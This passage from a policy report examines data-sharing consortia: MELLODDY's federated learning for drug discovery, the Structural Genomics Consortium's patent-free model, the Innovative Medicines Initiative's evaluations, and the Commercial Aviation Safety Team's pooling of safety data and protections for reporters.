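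Sanz and colleagues, many of whom worked for the companies involved, say that eTOX became part of everyday safety assessment. This is believable, since the companies had little reason to install a system they wouldn't use. But Sanz and colleagues don't report how many harmful compounds it caught early or how many animal tests it made unnecessary. A successor, eTRANSAFE, aimed to link animal results to outcomes in patients. It shared more than 10,000 studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, so companies were willing to keep sharing data this way.

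The initiative also helped partners share physical compounds. Its ESCulab project established the European Compound Collection, a chemical library that researchers outside the project could also use.

### Training a model without showing the data

Some data were too valuable to give even to a broker. Drug companies keep decades of results from assays, laboratory tests that measure what a compound does to a protein or a cell. Most of the compounds are not yet patented, so a rival that saw a list of them could learn what the company was working on. But computer models that predict assay results improve with more data, and each company had only its own.

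MELLODDY let ten drug companies train models on all of their data without showing it to one another. It began in June 2019 with 17 partners, including universities and technology firms, according to Borfitz's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019). The European Union and the companies funded it with €18 million over three years, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022).

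*MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2022) reports more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules, from more than 40,000 assays. Only about 100 million of these belonged to the main prediction tasks. Most of the rest came from quick bulk screening, which the partners used to help train the models but not to evaluate them.

The companies used federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own computers and exchange only the changes that their data make to it. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. Each company first ran the same software to put its data into a common format, removed the names of assays and their targets, and then loaded the data into its own closed cloud account.

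The model had two parts. A shared "trunk" turned a description of a molecule's structure into a set of internal features, and a private "head" used those features to predict the results of one company's assays. In the simplest version, if x is the description of the molecule, the trunk calculates

h = σ(W₀x),

where W₀ is a table of adjustable numbers and σ is a fixed non-linear function. Company p's head then calculates its predictions as Wₚh. All ten companies trained W₀ together, but each kept its own Wₚ. They did not need to run the same assays, or even to tell each other which ones they ran. They only needed the same chemical features to be useful for many different predictions.

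In each round of training, a company tested the model on a batch of its own data and worked out how to adjust the head and trunk to reduce the errors. It applied the changes to its head privately and sent the proposed changes to the trunk, in disguised form, to a central server. The server added up the ten companies' changes and returned the total, which every company used to update its trunk in the same way.

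The disguise was essential. Someone who saw a single company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether that company had used a given molecule. MELLODDY prevented this with secure aggregation, which lets a server add up numbers it cannot read. Suppose that three companies want to add their updates a, b and c. Each pair agrees on a secret random number (r, t and u), which one of them adds and the other subtracts. All three also add another secret, s, that the server doesn't know:

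- Company A sends a + r + t + s.
- Company B sends b − r + u + s.
- Company C sends c − t − u + s.

The random numbers r, t and u cancel in the sum, leaving a + b + c + 3s. The companies know s and can subtract 3s, but the server cannot recover the individual updates or their total.

A company could still discover from the total that somebody had used a particular molecule, though not who. That anonymity would fail if one company dropped out, because the others could compare the totals before and after. All ten therefore had to take part in every round, and the project's risk analysis suggested allowing companies to join or leave only in groups. The designers also assumed that members might try to learn each other's secrets but would not sabotage the training. They reasoned that a company feeding in false data would damage its own model more than its rivals'. This is plausible for ten companies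 that all wanted a good model, but the assumption would be riskier for members who cared less about the result.

The companies relied on other safeguards besides the mathematics. An outside firm audited the platform, the companies' own security experts checked it, and at least three companies had to review any later change to the code. A shared ledger recorded which computations had been run. The Pistoia Alliance's *Project MELLODDY webinar Q&A* explains that a central service could have kept the same records, but the members would have had to trust whoever ran it.

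The system was awkward to run. Only a company's own staff could enter its part of the platform, so engineers had to fix faults by giving those staff instructions remotely. One company's mistake could also force the others to repeat work. Computing for the final year cost only about $1.2 million, or $120,000 per company.

### How much did each company gain?

All ten companies got better predictions from the joint models than from models trained only on their own data. Oldenhof and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the gap between the score of a company's own model and a perfect score. The typical gain was 4% for sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2% for estimating the strength of an effect. A 4% gain would raise a score of 0.60 out of 1 to about 0.616. On the same scale, the range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions typically improved by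 10%.

The partners published the gains without saying which companies had made them. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* reported interim results, in which the median company's gain in confident predictions was 5.5% and the largest was 9.7%.

These are modest improvements for three years of work, though Heyndrickx and colleagues found markedly larger ones for assays of safety and of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Pooling may have helped more there because every company needs to know these things, whatever disease it is working on. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by less and less. All ten companies said they saw benefits and planned to use the models. The tests used results the companies already had, so they show that the models predict better, but not that drug development became faster or cheaper.

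The gains were also uneven, with companies that put in little data getting more out. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, told Amsen (2026) in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. A company with a huge archive already has a fairly good model, so its rivals' data add less. The membership calculation at the start of this report treated a unit of pooled research as worth the same to every member, but in MELLODDY it was apparently worth least to the companies whose data the others most needed.

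One solution would be to pay companies according to how much their data helped. The usual measure, the Shapley value, is a company's average effect on the result when it joins every possible group of the others. Ten companies can form 1,023 groups, and a separate model would have to be trained for each. Even a fast training run took about 34 hours, so doing them all one after another would take about four years, although smaller groups would need less time. The comparisons would also undermine secrecy, because an attacker would compare models trained with and without a company's data to find out what it had contributed. AI developers who pooled sensitive data in this way would have the same difficulty rewarding the largest contributor.

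### Did MELLODDY outlive its grant?

The ten-company system apparently did not continue after the grant ended, although the method did. The original plan included a paid service for the rest of the industry, according to CORDIS's *Teaching machines to help with drug discovery*, a page in the European Union's database of research projects. The project's last official report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, says only that the partners were discussing how to continue and expected to launch something in 2023. Amsen, writing in 2026, describes MELLODDY as an effort that ran from 2019 to 2022. The partners did release much of the software as open source.

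Later projects have tried to avoid its problems. The drug company Eli Lilly lets other firms use its prediction models through a service called TuneLab, in return for training the models on their data. Lilly interviews applicants partly to prevent unbalanced participation, and by April 2026 it had accepted about 50 of more than 600. Five companies are also testing federated learning on antibodies and other biological drugs in a project called FAITE.

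Others have concluded that the industry needs new data more than better ways to combine existing data. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to generate data together and publish it. AstraZeneca has joined a project led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium that does this. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) reports that federated learning is becoming more common but cannot help where the whole industry has too few observations, as it does on whether drugs work in patients.

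### What the evaluators counted

A group of experts reviewed the initiative in 2017, three years into its second phase. Their main positive finding was that competing companies had learned to trust each other and to work with universities and small firms. They saw promising developments towards the scientific goals but could not measure many of them, and they recommended better indicators, including some for social and economic benefits. They also heard complaints that the process for setting priorities lacked transparency and that some teams seemed to have a better chance of winning than others.

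The governing board, on which industry held half the seats, then approved ten indicators. Prognos used them in 2024 to judge the whole second phase. The table lists the eight for which Prognos reported both a numerical target and a result.

| Indicator | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research outputs, such as drug candidates or databases, that passed a milestone | 50 | 439 |
| New ways of classifying diseases or patients | 30 | 46 |
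| Tools and processes in use by industry partners | 50 | 524 |
| Publications | 1,500 | 2,167 |
| Projects with results open to outsiders | 50% | 58.3% |
| Contributions from outside the drug industry | €300 million | €270 million |
| Projects involving patient or health professionals' groups | 80% | 63.1% |
| Small and medium-sized firms' share of participations | 20% | 16.1% |

The count of 524 tools is hard to interpret because it includes animal models, biomarkers and standard operating procedures, and each counts as one however useful it is. The tools came from 56 projects, an average of about nine per project. The programme beat its target tenfold, which probably means that the target was too low or the definition of a tool too loose. Small firms' share of participation also depends on the method of counting. They made up 22% of the organisations that took part but only 16.1% of all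 participations, because larger organisations tended to join more projects.

Regulatory decisions are better evidence because someone outside the project makes them. Projects completed 24 regulatory procedures, twice the target. These included ten formal opinions on new methods and four marks certifying that a product met European safety requirements. One project, for example, developed two tests that could tell COVID-19 from flu and other respiratory infections. However, the 24 also include two requests for an opinion, which show only that a project applied.

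Prognos relied mainly on the programme's own documents and data, along with case studies and 20 interviews. All the interviewees had some connection with the programme. Eight had received project funding, and the others represented the programme, its partners or the states' advisory group. The evaluation had no comparison group of companies or projects outside the initiative. The evaluators also decided against a cost-effectiveness analysis, explaining that many benefits had yet to appear, the programme had several aims, and no similar programme existed for comparison.

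Those are fair reasons, but the value of the public spending is still unknown. Economists who studied SEMATECH at least tried to compare members with other firms, although their results were shaky. There is good evidence that companies in the European initiative shared data and used some of the results, but very little evidence on whether patients got better medicines sooner.

### Who chose the research?

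Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence on European policy, argued in 2020 that industry had used the initiative to direct public money towards its own priorities. Its report, *More private than public*, compared the initiative's projects with 25 areas in which the World Health Organization (WHO) had called for more research in 2013. The group searched the project descriptions and found none on hearing loss, tobacco use or severe bleeding after childbirth, and almost nothing on malaria or HIV.

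A keyword search can miss relevant work. For instance, the group found no project under "ischaemic heart disease" but acknowledged that three came under cardiovascular disease. Still, the WHO had said in 2013 that industry-led programmes such as this one had not yet dealt with neglected tropical diseases.

The initiative could answer that, by its own count, 80 projects accounting for €2.2 billion addressed 11 of 12 priority areas, all except osteoarthritis. The two counts differ partly because the initiative considered only the WHO priorities it regarded as relevant and had put in its own research agenda. Its count is therefore a weak defence against the charge that the agenda itself was wrong. A better defence is that 36% of the second phase's funding went to infections, including Ebola, COVID-19 and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, where companies often have little commercial reason to invest.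 Corporate Europe Observatory called the Ebola spending "very little, very late".

The group's most damaging evidence comes from EFPIA itself. Explaining how large companies would benefit, the federation said that projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway", and would in some cases save them a great deal of money. This is the sharing motive again, which Irwin and Klenow thought could not justify a subsidy. The initiative argued that its projects needed public support, and its website carried testimonials to that effect. The drug company GSK, for example, said that one project would "definitely not" have been possible without the initiative. Each claim could be true of some projects, but nobody has worked out how much money went to each kind.

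Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the initiative's executive director what counted as precompetitive. The director replied that it was "not possible to define the precompetitive space because it changes over time". The group took this to mean that the term covers whatever companies agree to work on together, which is close to how drug companies use it. That rule is reasonable for a privately funded consortium but harder to defend when taxpayers provide half the money.

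The critics are largely right about who set the topics. Prognos also found that industry played an important role in choosing them. But this influence is hard to separate from the companies' contributions. A company will search its archives and lend its scientists for a problem it wants to solve, and would probably offer much less for a topic somebody else chose. A programme that depends on voluntary in-kind contributions is therefore badly suited to diseases that companies expect to ignore, and governments would do better to pay for that research directly.

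The Innovative Health Initiative has made some concessions. Anyone can now suggest a topic through its website, and projects that run clinical studies must report for four years afterwards on their efforts to make any resulting products affordable. Industry still has half the votes on the governing board, and if the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs three quarters of all votes. The Commission can therefore block a work programme, but it needs at least half of industry's votes to adopt one.

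## Why do drug companies fund the Structural Genomics Consortium, which patents nothing?

In the early 2000s, large drug companies were separately working out the shapes of proteins. Aled Edwards, the consortium's chief executive, recalled in *A conversation with Aled Edwards*, a 2014 interview with Donner, that Rob Cooke and others at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) proposed pooling the work. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, was helping to build a synchrotron, a machine whose intense X-rays can reveal how the atoms in a protein are arranged, and wanted scientists to use it. GSK, Wellcome and Canadian funders gave the new consortium $95 million to solve the structures of 350 human proteins by mid-2007.

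The funders supplied the list of proteins. The consortium solved 465 structures by the deadline and another 692 by 2011, exceeding its second goal of 650. Its laboratories are in universities, but Edwards compared it to a company. It hires scientists to work on its own goals instead of bringing together professors with separate projects, and he said people lose their jobs if it misses a target.

The consortium later began making chemical probes, small molecules that bind to one protein and usually block it. A biologist can add a probe to diseased cells and see what changes, an early test of whether a drug against that protein might help patients. Each probe cost over $2 million to make, according to Edwards, and the consortium gave away more than 1,500 samples in 2013.

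The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Open Science Policy* requires the consortium and its scientists to make their results and materials public without restricting how anyone uses them, and bars them from patenting any of it. The rules cover all the research a scientist does while working for the consortium, including projects that someone else pays for. A scientist who wants an exception must ask the board, and if the board refuses, must give up either the project or the job.

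Companies that fund this work therefore seem to get nothing that their rivals don't get for free. The joining condition from the start of this report is hardest to meet in such cases. Edwards conceded that there was "some truth" in the objection that donating to the consortium helps competitors. Yet companies have paid for more than twenty years, so they must think they get something in return.

### What members get

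According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, a member that donates €5 million can nominate proteins for the consortium to study, work with it on probes, choose people for the consortium's board and scientific committees, and send its own scientists to work in the laboratories.

The right to nominate proteins is probably the most valuable of these. Humans have more than 20,000 proteins, so a company that leaves the choice to others may wait a long time for the structure it needs. Publishing that structure doesn't take away the benefit, because rivals may have no use for it.

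But a nomination could tell rivals what a company plans to work on. Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, found that companies could disclose their research problems through the consortium with little harm to their competitive position, an arrangement they call "mediated revealing". The consortium's Open Science Policy requires it to announce the general aims of each new project when it begins, so competitors can see what it is working on without necessarily learning who asked for it.

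A second obstacle, according to Perkmann and Schildt, is that academics may not care about the problems companies want solved. The consortium made such work more attractive by letting it also serve academic goals. This matters to companies because they are partly paying for the attention of scientists who might otherwise work on something else.

Members may also benefit from learning about results early. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Members & Technology Partners* states that they support the research without "advanced knowledge of outputs", but a company chemist who helps to make a probe must know about it before the public does. The chemist also learns which approaches failed and why, which may be more useful than a few months' notice and is much harder to get from a published paper.

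According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *Impact* page, the organisations that helped to make probes have been the most successful at turning that work into potential drugs, because of the knowledge and relationships they gained. This is plausible, but the page gives no figures. Companies also presumably volunteered to work on the proteins that interested them most, so they might have done better than outsiders anyway.

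Members also save time because they don't have to negotiate licences. Universities usually want a contract before they share a material or begin a joint project, and their lawyers may argue for months over who will own the results. The consortium's members have much less to argue about because nobody can own the results. The consortium distributed tens of thousands of DNA clones and thousands of probe samples with "hardly any transactional costs", according to *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, an article from within the organisation. Several rival companies can also work on the same molecule without first agreeing how to divide the rights.

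Public funding helps here too. Edwards thought that many academics would refuse to collaborate if drug companies were the only funders, whereas public involvement assures them that the work is for the public good. Easy access to materials helps explain why the consortium works efficiently, but it is a weak reason for any one company to pay, because outsiders benefit from it too.

### Does a dollar buy ten dollars of research?

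Edwards's main sales argument to potential members was that a company would get "$10 of research or more" for every $1 it spent on the consortium and its network, compared with $1 of research for every $1 it spent on its own. He gave no calculation, and the figure includes work by academic collaborators, some of whom would have been doing similar research anyway.

The consortium's first large probe project shows where the other dollars might come from. According to the consortium's 2010 presentation *Setting up partnerships to discover drug targets*, GSK, Pfizer and Novartis each contributed the work of eight full-time staff. Wellcome gave £4.1 million, Ontario $5 million and Sweden $3 million. Fifteen academic laboratories also took part, and the consortium valued the contributions at more than $50 million in total. Universities subsidise the work less visibly by covering overheads such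 as buildings and administration, which the consortium doesn't let them pay for with its grants.

Even if the tenfold figure is right, whether a company should join depends on how much of the other $9 would disappear if it stayed out. If all of it would, the company's dollar produces $10 of research, and joining pays as long as each dollar of that research is worth more than ten cents to the company. If the others would pay regardless, the company's dollar adds only $1 of research, which would have to be worth its full cost to that company alone. In that case, the company could have paid for the work in-house.

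One company's departure would be unlikely to make a government withdraw, but the departure of several might. Edwards said that governments kept asking why they were needed if industry saw the value of the work, while companies asked why they should pay for basic science. Each side apparently wanted the other to contribute.

### Why members may want outsiders to use the results

Free riders can help the companies that fund chemical probes. A company considering a new protein needs to know what the protein does and which diseases it affects. It could spend years finding out itself, or it could help publish a good probe for academics to use in their own experiments.

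The consortium released a probe called UNC0638 in June 2010, before publishing a paper about it. More than a dozen laboratories were soon using it, or planning to, in studies of leukaemia, prostate cancer, dormant HIV and cocaine addiction. No company would have paid for all of those experiments, but any company could read the results and start a drug programme if they looked promising. The probe's value to its funders depended partly on how many outsiders used it, much as an AI developer might benefit if other researchers improved a safety test it had published.

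This is a better reason for refusing patents than generosity, since a licence fee would deter some of the people whose experiments the companies want to see. It also helps explain why the consortium works mostly on little-studied proteins. Researchers tend to keep studying well-known proteins, and according to the presentation, a lack of good probes was part of the reason.

But a company that never joined could read the same papers. Outsiders' work benefits members and nonmembers alike, so it doesn't make joining better than staying out. Joining is better only if the member helps to choose or make the consortium's probes.

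### The RAND evaluation

In 2014, the research institute RAND Europe and Canada's Institute on Governance completed an evaluation of the consortium's model, which the consortium had commissioned. RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* used interviews with the people and organisations involved, among other methods. Funders told the evaluators that they valued reproducible research, and many saw the consortium as a way to reduce the risk of entering a new area of science. A clear majority of interviewees welcomed open access. Apart from scientific expertise, the strength they mentioned most often was collaboration between universities and industry.

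By 2013 the consortium had produced 1,195 protein structures, 17 probes and similar compounds, 98 antibodies and 452 scientific papers, according to the evaluation's figures in the review *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* (de Vrueh and Crommelin, 2017). Companies told the evaluators that pooling resources had saved them bureaucratic costs and made research more efficient.

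The economic figures are much less convincing. The evaluators estimated revenue from related products at more than C$60 million, but that figure rests on several assumptions and is less than the consortium received for its first four years. The estimate that work on finding reliable antibodies could save $1 billion in research spending comes from the spin-out company doing that work. According to de Vrueh and Crommelin, the evaluators considered the difficulty of attributing results to the consortium a key limitation.

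RAND Europe concluded that the model appealed to investors partly because it was more efficient than existing public or commercial research. The interviews support the claim that investors believed this, but showing that it was true would require a comparison with a similar organisation that patented its results. Edwards knew of no other partnership of this size that had ruled out patents, and said there were "no good measures" for comparing the productivity of such partnerships.

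The consortium's FAQ says that a new structure can cost as much as $1 million, but in 2010 the consortium put its own cost at about $150,000, including equipment. An American government programme had cut its costs to a similar level by the mid-2000s, so most of the saving probably comes from automation and scale, which require neither company funding nor a ban on patents.

### From a free probe to a private drug

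A probe is a research tool, and turning one into a medicine takes years of further work. A probe only has to block its protein reliably in a laboratory, but a drug must also reach the right part of the body, last long enough to work and avoid harming the patient.

The consortium's 2010 diagram shows where it expected companies to stop sharing. Making the probe and using it to study the protein's function are open to everyone. A company then screens compounds again and does new chemistry in private, before going on to toxicology and clinical trials. The Open Science Policy lets anyone, including a member, patent what they invent outside the consortium's projects, even if they used its results. Publishing the probe generally prevents anyone from patenting that molecule later, so companies have to compete by inventing better ones.

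Research on the protein WDR5 followed this path. The consortium released a probe for it, and the company Propellon based its own drug discovery programme on that work. The consortium presents Propellon's programme as a success, although Propellon doesn't appear on the consortium's lists of company members.

It also claims that discoveries made with its probes have "directly inspired" more than 85 clinical trials. That is a large number for about 200 probes, but many things can inspire a trial, and most experimental drugs fail.

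Edwards and others wanted to extend precompetitive research much closer to the finished drug. Around 2010 the consortium and Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit research organisation, proposed a partnership that would test new drugs in patients without patenting them. BioCentury's *Making the case for precompetitive clinical development* describes the aim as eliminating redundant research programmes.

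The consortium's main example was Aurora kinases, proteins that help cells divide. More than 60 organisations had early programmes to treat cancer by blocking them, and 15 compounds had reached clinical trials. The consortium estimated the total spending at over £200 million, with no results available "apart from rumours". If the first company to fail had published its data, the others might have saved a lot of money.

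That is more wasteful than duplicating protein structures, because trials cost much more. But by this stage a company may be close to a product, and it would have to give up the patents that let it recover the cost. The patent-free trials do not seem to have become part of the consortium's work. The consortium's *About SGC* describes a first decade spent on structures, a second on probes and a third on scaling up probes with the help of AI.

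### Who pays now?

The consortium now has over 250 scientists and has published more than 4,000 structures and 200 probes, according to a backgrounder from the Structural Genomics Consortium (2026). It leads Target 2035, an international effort to find molecules that can alter the activity of most human proteins by 2035. Making probes one at a time would be far too slow, so the plan is to train AI models to predict which molecules will bind to a protein. Public data are not yet plentiful or good enough to train them.

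LIGAND-AI, the project with Pfizer that AstraZeneca joined, is meant to supply those data. The five-year project began in January 2026 with 18 partners and a budget of more than €60 million, according to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *IHI Project LIGAND-AI Launches to Advance Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Drug Discovery* (2026). It will first test up to half a million compounds on about 2,000 proteins (Dellamonica, 2026). It aims to find starting points for drugs against more than 500 proteins, according to CORDIS. The partners will publish all the data.

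Target 2035 also gives outsiders a reason to contribute. A laboratory can send in a purified protein for screening. If it lets the consortium share the data, which are useful to everyone, it receives confirmed molecules that bind to its protein.

Most of the companies that were paying members a few years ago have left. The consortium listed nine for 2020 to 2025: AbbVie, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Genentech, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Merck & Co, Pfizer and Takeda. By spring 2026, only Janssen, Amgen and Bristol Myers Squibb were funding it directly. Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Novo Nordisk were contributing through LIGAND-AI, and the other seven of the original nine were no longer listed. GSK, whose scientists had proposed the consortium, had already left by 2020, as had Novartis and Eli Lilly.

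The consortium has published the new list without explaining the departures. The end of a five-year funding phase was a natural time to leave, and some companies may have had little interest in the turn towards AI. A company that leaves also loses little, since it can still use everything the consortium publishes. SEMATECH's members had more to lose by leaving, and most of its founders were still there after a decade. The patent-free consortium has been much worse than SEMATECH at keeping its members, although it has repeatedly found new ones.

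The change also makes the consortium more dependent on public programmes. At €5 million each, nine members would have paid €45 million in total, while three would pay €15 million, a quarter of LIGAND-AI's budget. LIGAND-AI belongs to the Innovative Health Initiative, whose predecessor matched company contributions with public money. Edwards's argument about multiplying a dollar is much stronger if a company's contribution brings in public money that would otherwise go elsewhere, though the multiple is probably closer to two than to ten.

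## How do airlines and their regulator share safety data, and has it prevented accidents?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members pool safety data instead of research money, was formed in response to a series of crashes in the 1990s. Robert Matthews, a safety analyst at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described its origins in AeroSafety World (2007). Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years.

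A month earlier, in January 1997, the airlines' trade association, Boeing and a pilots' union had formed a safety group that at first left the government out, according to *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, an account by Bozin, the trade association's safety director. Boeing had projected that, if the accident rate stayed the same while traffic grew, the world would lose nearly one airliner a week by 2016. The group published its own safety agenda in December 1997 and became a joint body with the government in mid-1998, when it merged its work with the FAA's. The team nevertheless gives 1997 as its founding date. NASA, the Department of Defense, engine makers and other unions also joined.

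Each member sent officials senior enough to commit it to specific actions. Industry and government each supplied one co-chair. Participation was voluntary, but members expected one another to do what they had agreed to. Nobody could pass on sensitive data from a meeting without the owner's permission. Rival airlines probably found this arrangement easier to accept than rival chipmakers would have, because a crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from all of them.

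### From old accidents to a list of measures

The team reviewed accidents from 1987 to 1996 that killed people or wrecked the aircraft. It sorted them by type and began with the three deadliest: flying a working aircraft into the ground, crashing during approach or landing, and losing control in flight.

For each type of accident, a group of experts from the member organisations reconstructed accidents step by step. They noted everything that had gone wrong, including problems the official investigators had not mentioned, and listed measures that might have prevented the accidents. The first group studied ten accidents and proposed 106 measures. Later groups listed 192 for approach and landing and 292 for loss of control. The measures ranged from safer propeller controls to ending the government's tracking of airlines' punctuality.

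The experts then scored each measure's effectiveness from 0 to 6, based on how well it would have prevented the accidents they had studied. A second group scored its feasibility from 1 to 3 by averaging six scores for whether the measure was technically possible, affordable, practical in daily operations, achievable on time, possible without lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) describes how the second group combined the two scores. If E is effectiveness and F is feasibility, a measure counted as high priority when

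E × F ≥ 5.1.

A measure with an effectiveness score of 3 needed a feasibility score of at least 1.7 to pass. A measure with an effectiveness below 1.7 could not pass even with the highest feasibility, and one that scored 5.1 or more passed even with the lowest. The group used its judgement to set the threshold after sorting the results.

The group sorted the 192 approach and landing measures into 20 projects, and 13 of these contained at least one measure that passed. Other teams or programmes were already dealing with six of the 13. The group merged one of the remaining seven into other projects, recommended another for further research and drew up detailed plans for the other five. Each plan named the organisation responsible for every task and gave a completion date.

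This method favours measures against accidents that have already happened. A proposal for no-blame reporting, with protection from lawsuits and prosecution, understandably fell below the threshold, since a reporting system doesn't stop any particular crash. But it can reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. Airlines still went ahead with related work under the plan for preventing flights into the ground.

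Cost was only one of the six parts of feasibility, so the team later set up a permanent group of analysts to compare projects in more detail. The analysts estimated each project's cost and how much risk it would remove, and members turned down expensive proposals that would have added little safety. According to AeroSafety World, the whole plan would cost government and industry about $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. These savings are the analysts' estimates, and Matthews had worked with the team for over ten years, but even a much smaller benefit would have justified the expense.

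### Warning pilots about the ground

The team's best-known project deals with accidents in which a qualified crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water without realising the danger. In one such accident, in December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. US airliners had carried ground warning systems since 1974. A newer version, the terrain awareness and warning system, also checks the terrain ahead and so warns the crew much earlier. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, the FAA's final report to the team (Potter, 2006), cites two government studies which found that the newer system could have prevented 95 to 100% of the accidents they examined.

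Terrain warnings were among the 13 high-priority projects. In August 1999 the members agreed on the Controlled Flight Into Terrain Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Terrain Avoidance Warning System (TAWS)* (1999), which made one FAA office responsible for the whole project and set dates for a technical standard, a binding rule, and the fitting of the system to new and existing aircraft. The members expected the project to cost about $328 million. They planned to track the share of the fleet that had the system and the rate of controlled flight into terrain accidents, which they wanted to reduce to zero.

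Airlines in the trade association were already fitting the system voluntarily to about 4,300 aircraft, over 90% of the fleet, and expected to be nearly finished in 2003. The FAA issued its rule in March 2000 and gave operators until March 2005 to comply. Potter reported that, by May 2006, no US-registered aeroplane with the system had ever had an accident of this kind. The business aviation association NBAA (2026) credited the technology with a 98% fall in such events among airlines over two decades.

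The system clearly works, but how much credit the Commercial Aviation Safety Team deserves is less clear. Accident investigators had already asked the FAA to study the technology and require it if it worked. The FAA had proposed its rule a year before the team's plan, and Boeing and Airbus were making the system standard on new aircraft. Most airlines would probably have had it by 2005 anyway. The team may have sped up adoption by getting airlines, manufacturers and the regulator to follow one timetable, and it kept dealing with problems after the equipment was installed.

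For example, pilots reported that the system sometimes gave warnings when there was no danger, and some had started to take the warnings less seriously. Safety experts used these reports to find what was causing the false alarms. The team then adopted two measures to reduce them, and pilots reported fewer, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). Accident records would have revealed this problem only after a crew ignored a real warning and had an accident.

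### Reports, recorders and a shared database

Many of the reports come from the Aviation Safety Action Program, through which airline employees can tell their company and the FAA about mistakes, including rule violations. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. Airlines also analyse data their aircraft record on ordinary flights. An airline might learn from the recordings that crews often approach a certain runway too fast, even if nobody has reported it, but it would need the crews' reports to find out why.

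Since 2007 the FAA and the industry have combined such information in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. One airline may see a problem only a few times a year and regard it as bad luck, while the combined data may show that it is common. By 2018 the programme included 46 scheduled airlines, and its data covered operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline flights. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team had by then adopted more than 100 measures, the latest 22 of them based on ASIAS data.

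In 2017, an airline crew landed by mistake on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. They reported it themselves and explained that the taxiway lights were the only ones they could see. Investigators found that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, a fault that could also have misled the next crew. If the pilots had expected to lose their licences, they might have said much less.

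Airlines can choose whether to adopt the team's measures, but the FAA's inspectors may watch an airline more closely if it has not considered a risk that the team or ASIAS has identified. Since March 2018 the FAA has also required every scheduled airline to have its own system for finding and managing risks.

### Protection for people who report

Pilots and airlines have several protections when they share safety data, each with exceptions. The oldest is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can report to NASA instead of the FAA, and NASA has no power to punish them. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database, but they pass reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

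Federal rules also bar the FAA from using a report to NASA as evidence against the person who sent it, again except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns about the same mistake from radar or a witness, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported the event to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and have had no violation in the previous five years. The event also must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Pilots therefore have a strong reason to report a mistake even when they think somebody has already noticed it.

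Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, the FAA normally responds to an honest mistake with training or better procedures. It can still take legal action over reckless behaviour, flagrant violations or a refusal to fix the problem. For years it was unclear which cases qualified for this leniency. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that weak guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse of the program", according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. The inspector general told the FAA to clarify which incidents the program excluded and to remind employees that it was not an amnesty. The FAA also needed a central database of the reports to look for trends.

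Congress separately addressed the fear that the public, or lawyers suing an airline, might obtain the data. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) lets the agency designate such information as protected. The agency then generally does not release it, even under the Freedom of Information Act. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team lists this rule as number 10 among its own safety measures, according to SKYbrary's *SE010* (2022).

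These protections have exceptions too. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) would protect data given to a new umbrella body for the safety teams, but it excludes crimes, substance abuse, falsified reports, and reckless or deliberate violations. It also excludes information that shows a general "lack of care, judgment, or responsibility", a vague phrase that could describe many honest mistakes. The FAA could also publish summaries without names to explain rule changes.

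The proposal would also keep confidential whether an airline has carried out the measures that members agreed on. This may encourage airlines to admit delays, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether they have kept their promises. AI developers would face the same choice if they agreed to share incident reports.

### Did fatality risk fall by 83%?

The FAA has said that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. It credits the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements* says that the team reported the 83% fall by 2007 and, less carefully, attributes all of it to the team's measures.

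Neither account explains how the figure was calculated. It must use a baseline longer than the single year 1998, or a measure of risk other than the number of deaths, because the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists one death on US airlines in 1998 and three in 2008.

The team's analysts had published a lower figure in 2007. They estimated that its projects had removed 73% of the risk by the end of that financial year, just short of the 80% goal. This was not a measured fall in deaths. The analysts had gone back to the old accidents, given each one a weight for its severity, and estimated how likely the projects would have been to prevent it. In simplified form, if accident i has weight sᵢ and the projects would have prevented it with probability pᵢ, then

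share of risk removed = Σsᵢpᵢ / Σsᵢ.

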